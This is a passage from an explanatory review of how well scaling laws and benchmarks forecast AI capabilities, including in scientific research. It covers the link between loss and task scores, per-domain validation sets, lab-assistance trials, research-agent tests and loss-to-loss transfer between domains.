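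BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend appeared in Gadre's wider range, so some tasks that seem to have no trend may only need more data to show one. Lourie and colleagues left SIQA, another of the ten tasks, out of their analysis because the testing software in at least some of Gadre's runs had the wrong answer key.

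All this evidence comes from two existing sets of models, which may share unnoticed biases. Lourie and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current practice, and think better ways of measuring and fitting might solve the problem.

### The probability of wrong answers

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained part of the problem for multiple-choice tests. They traced how individual questions were scored in 12 benchmarks, using five model families. A question usually counts as right if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other listed answer, so the result also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers.

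Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. Its loss on that answer is 0.92 nats, however it divides the remaining 0.6 among the wrong answers. If it divides the 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model's top choice is correct, but if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, its top choice is wrong.

A larger model can have a lower loss and still score worse on a task. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the correct answer and 0.01 to the most tempting wrong one. A larger model, which is better at recognising plausible answers, might assign them 0.30 and 0.35. Its loss on the correct answer is 1.2 nats, compared with 3.9 for the small model, but it picks the wrong answer while the small model picks the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tend to rise together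 as compute increases, but that for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measured how closely models' results on each question in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, correlated with training compute. For the log-probability of the correct answer, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Only 40 per cent did when the measure was the probability of the correct answer divided by the total for all the listed answers. The correlations weakened again when answers were marked right or wrong, and the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore them.

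Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the mark on a question only if one of them has enough probability to compete with the correct answer. There is no reason for such a change on one question to balance a change on another.

The loss in an ordinary scaling law is an even worse guide to performance on a task, because it averages over a whole text collection and most of the tokens have nothing to do with the question. Schaeffer's explanation doesn't cover tests in which the model writes its own answer, so it can account for only some of the irregular patterns that Lourie and colleagues found.

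### How much error remains when the loss is known

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the step from loss to score on its own. It used a logistic formula to estimate scores on 66 tasks from each model's true loss, so none of the error came from predicting the loss. The average error was 3.56 percentage points. It was about four times as large on model families that were not in the original fit as on repeat runs of familiar models.

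The scores did not vary much, which makes an error of 3.56 points less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, the formula's average error was 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for guessing the average score from the fitting data. The formula beat that guess by more on ARC Challenge, with an error of 3.2 points compared with 5.3.

Hu and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its earlier ones and from its loss on individual tokens. This reduced the average error to 1.99 points. About 90 per cent of the improvement remained when the network received only the earlier scores, and adding the average loss did not help. Early scores on the task were evidently more useful than the loss for predicting later ones.

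The network also made good predictions for 13 tasks that the researchers had left out of its training. But it needed a model's scores on those tasks from the first 20 per cent of that model's training run, so it can't forecast performance on a task that nobody has tested. The researchers tried it only on multiple-choice tasks.

### Cases where loss does track performance

Under controlled conditions, lower loss often goes with better results. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) covers models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and some on paraphrases. On every task, all the runs fell on a single curve relating loss to performance, and performance moved steadily in one direction as loss changed.

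In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers pretrained models on particle-physics data and then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a specific task. They compared 141 pretrained models on each of two tasks, averaging five fine-tuning runs per model. Models with lower pretraining loss were consistently better at background rejection, which means discarding the common particle events that physicists don't want. Physicists can use this relationship to estimate the compute needed to reach a performance target. The paper adds that its results are not evidence that loss alone predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions.

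Fine-tuning may partly explain the contrast with proteins. The physics models were fine-tuned on the task before being tested, whereas the protein models ranked mutations using only what they had learned from sequences. If so, pretraining loss should predict performance better when there are many examples of the target task to train on.

### Predicting scores directly from compute

Another way to avoid an unreliable link between loss and score is to leave the loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, did this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Their formula is

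−log Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute and Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. The constants A and α are different for each benchmark. The resulting curve can be S-shaped, with scores that rise slowly, then faster, then level off.

The team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The training data was 75 per cent web text, 15 per cent code and 10 per cent mathematics. The 12 benchmarks covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The team tested the formula by fitting it to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, then predicting the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

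A formula that predicts task scores directly, without first predicting the loss, had an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two methods that predicted the loss and then converted it into scores had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues think that mistakes in the predicted loss grow during this conversion.

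This is an improvement, and it shows that benchmark scores can be predictable. It doesn't contradict Lourie and colleagues, though, because Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and data mixture fixed and fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. That cutoff excludes the flat part of the curve on a breakthrough task, where a forecaster most needs help. Krajewski and colleagues also say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task.

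The curves also depend on the training data. When the team trained models only on C4, a dataset of general web text, the formula again fitted well for eight benchmarks, but the models did little better than chance on code and mathematics. Curves from these models would have been useless for forecasting performance in either subject.

Two features of the method limit its use for long-range forecasts. In the formula, every score reaches 100 per cent with enough compute, so a forecaster who applies it to a scientific task assumes that scale will solve the task, and the data can only affect the estimate of how much compute that takes. A variant introduced for benchmarks with faulty questions allows a lower ceiling. The tested range of compute is also short. The Direct Approach example in an earlier section required 2 × 10^33 FLOP, about 50 billion times the compute of the largest models in this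 test.

### A validation set for each domain

Researchers can also keep using loss but measure it on more relevant text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, which predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers and then converts it into a score. The small models needed for the fit use roughly 1 per cent of the target model's compute. Schaeffer's results suggest that this loss should follow compute closely, but the conversion into a score still does not account for the wrong answers.

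*SuperValid*, a method from Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Ant Group, uses a separate validation set for each of six domains: knowledge, reasoning, two levels of mathematics and two kinds of programming. To build each set, a language model reads the domain's benchmark questions and lists the concepts needed to answer them. A search program finds web passages about those concepts, another language model removes the irrelevant passages, and the first model rewrites the rest into new explanations, questions and solutions. The six sets contain about 86,000 samples. The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve relating a model's loss on a domain's set to its average score on that domain's benchmarks.

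The test covered 16 benchmarks and 14 openly available models from several developers. The mean squared error across all settings was 0.00151, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. In the knowledge domain, the typical error was 2.6 points. It rose to 4.8 when the team used the web passages without rewriting them, and to 8.5 when they used the benchmark questions with the correct answers filled in. These errors measure how well a curve fits existing models, which is an easier test than predicting the performance of larger ones.

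The method's main advantage appears when the training data change. Sun and colleagues trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. The ordinary validation loss jumped, so its relationship with scores no longer held. The relationship between the SuperValid loss and scores stayed nearly the same. In another experiment, the SuperValid loss also followed a regular scaling curve for models with 10 million to 324 million active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token).

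A forecaster could build such a set for chemistry or medicine without training any new models. But the set would inherit the gaps and biases of the benchmarks used to create it, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared models that divide text into tokens differently, so the models' losses per token are less comparable.

### Attainable scores

Models with the same training compute can have very different scores, partly because of differences in post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. A curve fitted to average scores combines the results of good and bad training methods. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. This is more useful for forecasting, because developers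 will try to copy the best methods.

The study used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones, for models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the upper edge of the scores. They estimated that the attainable score at 10^24 FLOP was 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. It was 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 54 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

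Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the following three months. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. The average error in this share across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a fixed threshold that ignored compute. The test covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it shows that the curves hold for newer models but does not show whether they hold for larger ones.

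The curve for mathematics kept shifting upward with newer models. In a separate analysis based on model size and release date, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3 per cent for the earliest models to 94 per cent for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. A curve fitted to the early mathematics results would have given forecasts that were far too low.

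How much post-training improves scores also depends on the task. Models without post-training were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A scaling law for pretraining loss leaves out this improvement.

### What the methods need from the target domain

| Method | What the test covered | Error | Data needed from the target domain |
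|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | the last 80 per cent of a training run | 2.0 points on average | a benchmark, and scores from the start of the run |
| Krajewski and colleagues | up to 6.7 times as much compute | 2.0 points on average | a benchmark, and a series of models that beat guessing, trained on a suitable mixture |
| Sun and colleagues | fit to 14 existing models | about 4 points | benchmarks for the domain, and general text that covers its concepts |
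| Zhang and colleagues | models from the next three months | share of models below the curve off by 2.2 points on average | a benchmark, and scores from many models of known compute |

All four methods need a benchmark in the target domain and scores on it from existing models. Obtaining these is much cheaper than doing a full set of training runs, because a forecaster can test models that others have trained. Zhang and colleagues could recover nearly the same curves with about 20 per cent of the testing budget, and with as little as 5 per cent for GPQA. A field with a good set of exam questions could therefore have scaling data within weeks. The next section covers scientific work that has no suitable benchmark, where none of these methods can be used.

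## Scientific work that training loss does not measure

Much scientific work doesn't fit into a benchmark. A scientist chooses a question that may take a year to answer, runs experiments whose results nobody knows yet, and has to notice when an approach has failed. Language models learn from papers that describe the outcome of this work, but a model's loss on those papers is weak evidence of whether it could do the work itself.

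### Results that depend on experiments

In his 2023 summary of the Direct Approach, Barnett treated proposing hypotheses, devising experiments and collecting data as part of a single step, writing a good paper. He reasoned that any process that reliably produces good and honest papers must also do the rest. One reader replied that most science requires looking at the world. Scientists spend so much on equipment because they can't check their ideas by reading, and only some results can be predicted from existing text.

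This objection would hold even if a model reproduced the probabilities of scientific text perfectly. Its reducible loss would be zero, and no judge could tell its papers from real ones by reading them. But the model would have run no experiments, so it would have made up the results. They would look as plausible as real results and would often be wrong, which a judge could discover only by repeating the experiment. The earlier chess example is different because choosing moves is all of the work in chess, whereas scientific work also includes the experiments that a paper reports.

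Loss also gives very little weight to a paper's findings. Suppose the main finding of a 5,600-token paper is one of four equally plausible outcomes. A model that can only guess has a total loss on the paper ln 4, or 1.39 nats, higher than a model that knows the answer. This is a difference of 0.00025 nats per token. The reducible loss of 0.009 nats per token in the earlier worked example is equivalent to about 36 such guesses in every paper.

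Some of the "irreducible" loss can become reducible once a model can examine the world, as in the four-outcome example. Even a perfect reader of the earlier literature may face 1.39 nats of uncertainty before the experiment, which then removes all of it. We can't use a scaling law for text to predict how quickly models get better at choosing and running such an experiment.

### Novelty

Another reader pointed out that important new papers go beyond the existing literature, so they are not typical samples of it. The formula might therefore measure how coherently a model can restate what scientists already know. A third reader proposed testing whether a model given only the information available to Newton before he found his laws of motion would reach equivalent insights. Such tests are hard to build because modern text is full of Newton's laws and there are few comparable discoveries in history.

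Barnett called the point about new papers a good one. He replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and added that GPT-3.5 could already write original poetry. The example is fair but limited, because a new theory, unlike a new poem, has to be true.

He agreed that science takes a lot more than thinking well, including experiments, so models that reasoned as reliably as people might not have a large effect on science straight away. He had assumed that transformative AI would follow once such models existed, but he had not defended this assumption and found it questionable himself. His estimate is therefore best read as a forecast of reasoning ability. A forecast of automated science would also need an estimate for the other work that science requires.

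### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can test one part of this ability with text alone, by describing a recent experiment and asking a model to predict the result. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 such questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, too late for the tested models to have learned the answers in training. They turned off web search. Some questions were multiple choice, some required a written prediction and some required a number, which had to fall within a range that experts considered acceptable.

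The 15 models answered between 14 and 26 per cent of the questions correctly. Human specialists, each working in their own subfield, answered about 20 per cent correctly. The specialists scored 9 per cent in chemistry, 23 per cent in biology and 26 per cent in physics, and the models also tended to do worst in chemistry. The specialists' low scores suggest that many of the results could not be predicted from the description.

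The specialists were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5 per cent on questions they thought impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80 per cent on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent however predictable they rated the result. This difference matters more than the overall score to a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip.

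Sehwag and colleagues also compared the models' scores at predicting experiments with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The correlation was about 0.46, so the exam scores account for roughly a fifth of the variation in prediction scores. Because the comparison included at most 15 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8.

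The scores don't form a scaling series either. The public leaderboard from Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, includes two model families at two sizes each. Two different versions of Llama scored 14.7 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 18.2 per cent with 70 billion. Qwen 3 scored 17.0 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 16.6 per cent with 235 billion. With 405 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone, so it is hard to say whether size made any difference.

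### Predicting scientific advances

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, by Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), tested whether models can predict scientific progress. The team collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Those in the natural sciences came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI came from lists of prominent papers and benchmark leaderboards. Language models turned these advances into 17,429 questions. Each question required a model to predict whether an advance would happen, choose the technical approach behind it from four options, propose an approach of its own, or give the month of publication.

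The main results cover events after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 was the best of the six models at choosing the approach. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It scored 49 per cent on whether an advance would happen at all, no better than a coin toss, and the other five models also scored close to 50 per cent.

The scientific fields ranked differently depending on the question. The table gives averages over the six models for three of the fields. The timing score is 1 for the exact month and falls by about 10 per cent with each month of error.

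| Field | Correct approach chosen (per cent) | Timing score |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.5 | 0.272 |
| AI | 53.4 | 0.481 |
| Chemistry | 48.1 | 0.198 |

A forecaster who saw only the first column would expect models to predict developments in biology better than those in AI, and one who saw only the second would expect the opposite. But the timing scores are a weak measure of foresight. Guessing the average publication date for every event would have scored better than all six models, although nobody could have known that date in advance. The models' dates were mostly too late and clustered around a few months.

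Skills also improved unevenly between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. When the models proposed their own approaches, the average score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, but the score for resembling what scientists later did rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Two models are too few to fit a scaling curve, and these two differ in much more than scale.

Wu and colleagues then let models search the web for information on 500 of the events. For events after GPT-5.4's training data ended, its timing score rose by 0.07 when it could find only material from before its cutoff, and by a further 0.44 when it could search without a date limit. The unrestricted search could turn up the published result itself. Evidently, the earlier literature contained little of what the model needed, or the model couldn't use it.

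There is some evidence for the second explanation. When asked whether each of 100 AI advances would happen, volunteers who received the same background material as GPT-4o were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for the model. But the volunteers answered after many of the events had taken place, and although they had instructions to skip any they recognised, they may still have half-remembered some results. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

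### Help in the laboratory

Written questions do not test the physical side of science. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on up to five laboratory tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the researchers had chosen for their high scores on biology benchmarks.

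Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. The models may have helped with growing cells, where 69 per cent of their users succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

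Language models had already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, so the lack of a clear benefit in the trial shows that those scores are a poor guide to how much a model will help a beginner in the laboratory. The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

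The trial also measured how well assisted novices performed, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same models. Those models date from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available partway through the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. No comparable trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published.

The laboratory trial and the two prediction studies compare fields, tasks or conditions at roughly one point in time. They give good reason to doubt that skill at one kind of scientific work can serve as a proxy for skill at another. But they don't measure how fast any of these skills improve with scale, so models could still improve fastest at chemistry, where they now do worst.

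### Cheap and costly checking

One of Barnett's readers predicted in 2023 that AI would improve faster in code and mathematics than in other fields, because a model can act there and learn from the results at little expense. Later results fit this prediction. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI methods that generate and score many candidate solutions have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. These methods work in mathematics and program search because a computer can check each candidate almost instantly and at almost no expense.

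A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and may only partly answer the question. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* says that biology can't match the speed-ups of computer hardware, partly because biological processes often take hours or days. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to bring very rapid progress in biology, but he lists data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of biology as the main difficulties in a passage quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*.

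When results are easy to check, it is easier to improve a model and to measure the improvement, since a team can run thousands of attempts and count the successes. Forecasters will therefore have the most data on research tasks in the fields where AI is likely to advance fastest, and a trend from those fields will probably be too optimistic for the others.

AI research includes both tasks with a numerical score and tasks without one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list several recent experiments in which agents beat skilled people at scored tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. They tested agents on unscored work by taking the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model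 use and additional computing time to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault they needed human help with was a bug in the software that ran them. Yet human graders scored their two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that the graders later criticised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

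GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, failed in similar ways on one of the two questions, although it used up its budget in just over two days. So the failures are probably not specific to one model or one piece of software. The same research group had earlier seen an agent build and release a phone app on its own.

Two papers are a very small sample, and two failures in two attempts are, on their own, compatible with a true success rate of up to about 78 per cent. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The detailed record of what went wrong is stronger evidence than the two grades. The team plans to repeat the test with more papers and newer models.

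AI-written papers have occasionally passed blind peer review. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

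### What a usable series would require

For research, the kind of law that Barnett and Besiroglu wanted could relate scale directly to the share of projects that succeed. Forecasters would then not have to convert loss into k-performance or guess how closely a judge reads.

All the models would have to attempt the same tasks without having seen the answers. This is difficult when the tasks come from recent science. Wu and colleagues tested each model on events after its training data ended, so GPT-5.4's test covered about eight months and GPT-4o's more than two years. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used has since become public, so future models may learn its findings in training. A team can avoid the problem by testing all its models at once, or by keeping the answers secret until every model has been tested.

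The models should also differ in scale but otherwise be as similar as possible, so a series of commercial models from different years is unsuitable, however many a team tests.

The tasks have to be easy enough for the smaller models to succeed sometimes, because scores that are all zero don't show a trend. Partial credit for intermediate steps can help. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within their tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step than of the group without. But the group with language models was no more likely to finish the core tasks, so a team using partial credit would have to check that progress through the early steps predicts finishing the task.

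The remaining requirement is enough graded attempts. Suppose a team gives 100 research projects to each of five models, making 500 attempts. Each model is trained with three times as much compute as the one before, and the success rates are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent. If each attempt costs $3,000, the budget Kirgis and colleagues allowed, model use costs $1.5 million. If an expert needs two days to grade each attempt, grading takes 1,000 days, or more than four working years.

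Even this series would support only a rough forecast. An S-shaped curve fitted to the five success rates reaches 90 per cent at about 80 times the compute of the largest model, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 17 to 1,700 times. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, the curve has the right shape and the graders make no mistakes. If graders misjudged a tenth of the failures and a tenth of the successes, the measured success rate would rise from 26 to 58 per cent instead of from 20 to 60, and the team would underestimate how much scale helps.

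A series on predicting experimental results would be far cheaper. The 405 questions in *SciPredict* cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours each. The questions already exist and software can mark the answers, so testing another model costs very little. A team could test a controlled family of models on them today to learn how scale affects one of the many skills a research project needs.

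## Predicting a domain's scaling law from small runs or from another domain

A forecaster may be able to predict a domain's scaling law even if nobody has run a full scaling series in that domain. One option is to train many very small models in the target domain. Another is to take a law already measured in another domain and adjust it using a handful of target runs, the beginning of a single run, or just a sample of the target data. The less evidence forecasters use from the target domain, the more they have to assume about how the two domains are related.

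### Many small runs

Small models take little compute to train, but researchers have often found that scaling laws fitted to them are unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning. They trained language models of 4 million to 34 million parameters on one collection of web text, fitted Hoffmann's formula to the best results, and used it to predict the loss of models with 268 million parameters. At each size they tried random combinations of seven settings, including the learning rate and the batch size. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit, and with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. Its predictions became accurate only with 256 combinations.

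Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million parameters. (Bits per character is a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.) A team that tries only a few combinations will therefore tend to underestimate how well its smallest models can perform, and so overestimate how much scale helps.

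These runs take little compute. If training data grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations at each of the four fitted sizes takes 1,024 runs, more than twice as many as in Hoffmann's study, but only about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

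The predictions for the largest models were typically off by about 0.004 bits per character, which is more than accurate enough to plan a training run. But that error is roughly 0.01 nats per token, as large as the entire gap in the Direct Approach example, and the test models were only eight times larger than the largest models used for the fit. Lourie and colleagues found that when extrapolated further, fits to separate samples of runs diverged because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

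Prediction errors would grow with the distance extrapolated even if the irreducible loss were known exactly. Suppose a team measures four sizes, each double the last, and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A measurement error at the largest size carries over in full to a prediction one doubling beyond it. In a prediction ten doublings beyond it, the error is 3.7 times as large.

Uncertainty about the irreducible loss can also change which of two designs appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. One design scaled better over the sizes they tested. The fits predicted that the other design would eventually overtake it when each had its own irreducible loss, but not when both had the same one.

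This evidence comes from a single text collection, so proteins or crystals may need a different number of runs. Tuning also mattered for the simulated magnets discussed earlier, and some of the flat or irregular curves in other sciences may partly reflect poor tuning. But tuning cannot reveal a bend outside the tested range, such as the crossover for metals. Small runs save compute but no laboratory work, because even a tiny model needs examples from the target domain.

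### Loss-to-loss prediction

A forecaster who already has a law for one collection may need far fewer runs on the next. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six collections, which included general web text, mathematics and computer code. They paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training data, and found that the two losses followed

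L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

Here L₀ and E₀ are the loss and irreducible loss in the source collection, L₁ and E₁ are those in the target, and K and κ are fitted constants. The target's size and data exponents are κ times the source's, so they are the same when κ is 1.

Across all pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72, so the curves had similar exponents but differed more in level. Even these differences in κ matter over a long extrapolation. In the Direct Approach example, with the starting loss unchanged, a κ of 0.88 would raise the compute estimate about 19-fold, and a κ of 1.13 would lower it about 12-fold.

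Brandfonbrener and colleagues then tested the method with only eight small runs on the target collection. The forecaster needs to estimate only K, κ and E₁, because the source law supplies the rest. The translated laws explained 98.6 to 99.1 per cent of the variation in loss among all 88 target models, almost as much as laws fitted to all 88. Separate laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45 and 97.5 per cent.

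That comparison stayed within the range of scale of the source runs. A harder test was to forecast how well 3.3-billion-parameter models, trained with about 20 times as much compute, would predict the correct answers to benchmark questions. On HellaSwag, the better of two loss-to-loss methods had an error of 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for extrapolating directly from compute. On ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, the errors were 10.2 and 14.3 per cent. On MMLU's science and technology questions, direct extrapolation was slightly better. The loss-to-loss methods also had the advantage of using the result of a large run on the source collection.

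The formula implies that the best model size for a given compute budget is the same in every collection. This was roughly true of the six collections the team tested, but it may not be true of proteins. Serrano's protein study, whose evidence is weak, found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.27, compared with about 0.5 for text. If that is right, no choice of K and κ can make the text law fit proteins.

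In the same experiments, Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured how models trained on one collection performed on another. As models trained on web text with little code got better at predicting web text, they improved less and less on code. The fitted curves for loss on code levelled off well above the loss of models trained directly on code. Scientific papers may follow the same pattern, in which case ordinary web text could not make up for a shortage of them.

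The training data also affect how loss relates to performance on tasks. According to Lourie and colleagues, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even when their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. The two transformer designs in *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted this pattern on several benchmarks. A forecaster can therefore reuse a curve relating loss to performance when developers change the network, but has to measure it again when they change the data.

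### Learned predictors

Hu and colleagues also used other people's runs to train a neural network that predicts task scores. The 144 training runs covered models of six sizes on 24 text collections. The network's inputs describe compute as relative steps between tests, so it can handle models of very different sizes. It had lower errors than fixed formulas even for models of up to 12 billion parameters, twelve times the size of the largest model in its training data, and for a 7-billion-parameter model that was only partly a transformer.

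The network also estimates its own uncertainty. Ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of later scores contained 77.6 per cent of them. When Hu and colleagues used it to predict which of two training runs would finish with the higher score, it was right 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for a logistic formula.

But because the network needs the first fifth of a run as input, its predictions reach at most five times the observed compute, and it gives no scaling law for larger models. A version for proteins or crystals would have to learn from many training runs in those fields, each tested regularly during training, and anyone with those runs would already have much of the missing scaling data.

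### Meta-Scaling Laws

In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) try to predict a target domain's scaling law without training any models in that domain. They treat the target data as an altered version of the source data and estimate how much useful information the alteration has destroyed.

Their measure is based on mutual information, I(X;Y), which is how much uncertainty about an answer Y disappears once a perfect predictor has seen the input X. For a language model, X is the preceding text and Y is the next token. If an alteration turns X into X′, its information resolution is

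ρ = I(X′;Y) / I(X;Y)

A value of 1 means that all the useful information survives, and a value of 0.5 means that half of it does.

Reversible changes, such as giving every word in the vocabulary a new code number, have a ρ of 1. Han and colleagues argue that such changes leave the exponents and the irreducible loss unchanged. Anyone who can predict Y from X can predict it equally well from X′ by first undoing the change, so the best possible loss is the same. A learning algorithm that undoes the change needs no extra examples, which preserves the data exponent. A network's layers can perform the reversal, so the size exponent also stays the same. When Han and colleagues applied reversible changes to text, images and speech, the scaling curves hardly changed.

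The proof assumes that the learner can undo the change. Encryption is also reversible, but a model trained on well-encrypted text without the key would learn almost nothing. The form in which a network handles information can matter as much as the amount, as the different exponents of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's force fields show. The result for reversible changes is therefore most reliable for simple re-encodings like those in the experiments.

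For changes that destroy information, the proposed law is

L = A/N^α + (B/D^β) × ρ^(−ν) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

With ρ = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. As ρ falls, the factor ρ^(−ν) increases the data penalty, because the model learns less from each example. The last term raises the irreducible loss, because adding more degraded data cannot restore what is missing. Researchers estimate ν, κ and μ by degrading the source data to different degrees and training models on each version. This κ is unrelated to the κ in loss-to-loss prediction.

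The last term has a firm mathematical basis. The lowest possible cross-entropy is H(Y) − I(X;Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing any input and I(X;Y) is the information the input provides about the answer. Destroying a share 1 − ρ of that information raises the minimum by I(X;Y) × (1 − ρ), so in theory μ is 1 and κ equals I(X;Y). The factor ρ^(−ν) is less certain, because the paper's proof gives ν = 1 for added noise but the fitted value for noisy clinical signals was about 0.12.

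### Tests on hospital data

The two main tests use MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records. In one, models used vital signs and laboratory results to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Han and colleagues added noise to the signals and calculated ρ from the strength of the noise. They left out one noise level, estimated ν, κ and μ from the others, and predicted the scaling law at the omitted level.

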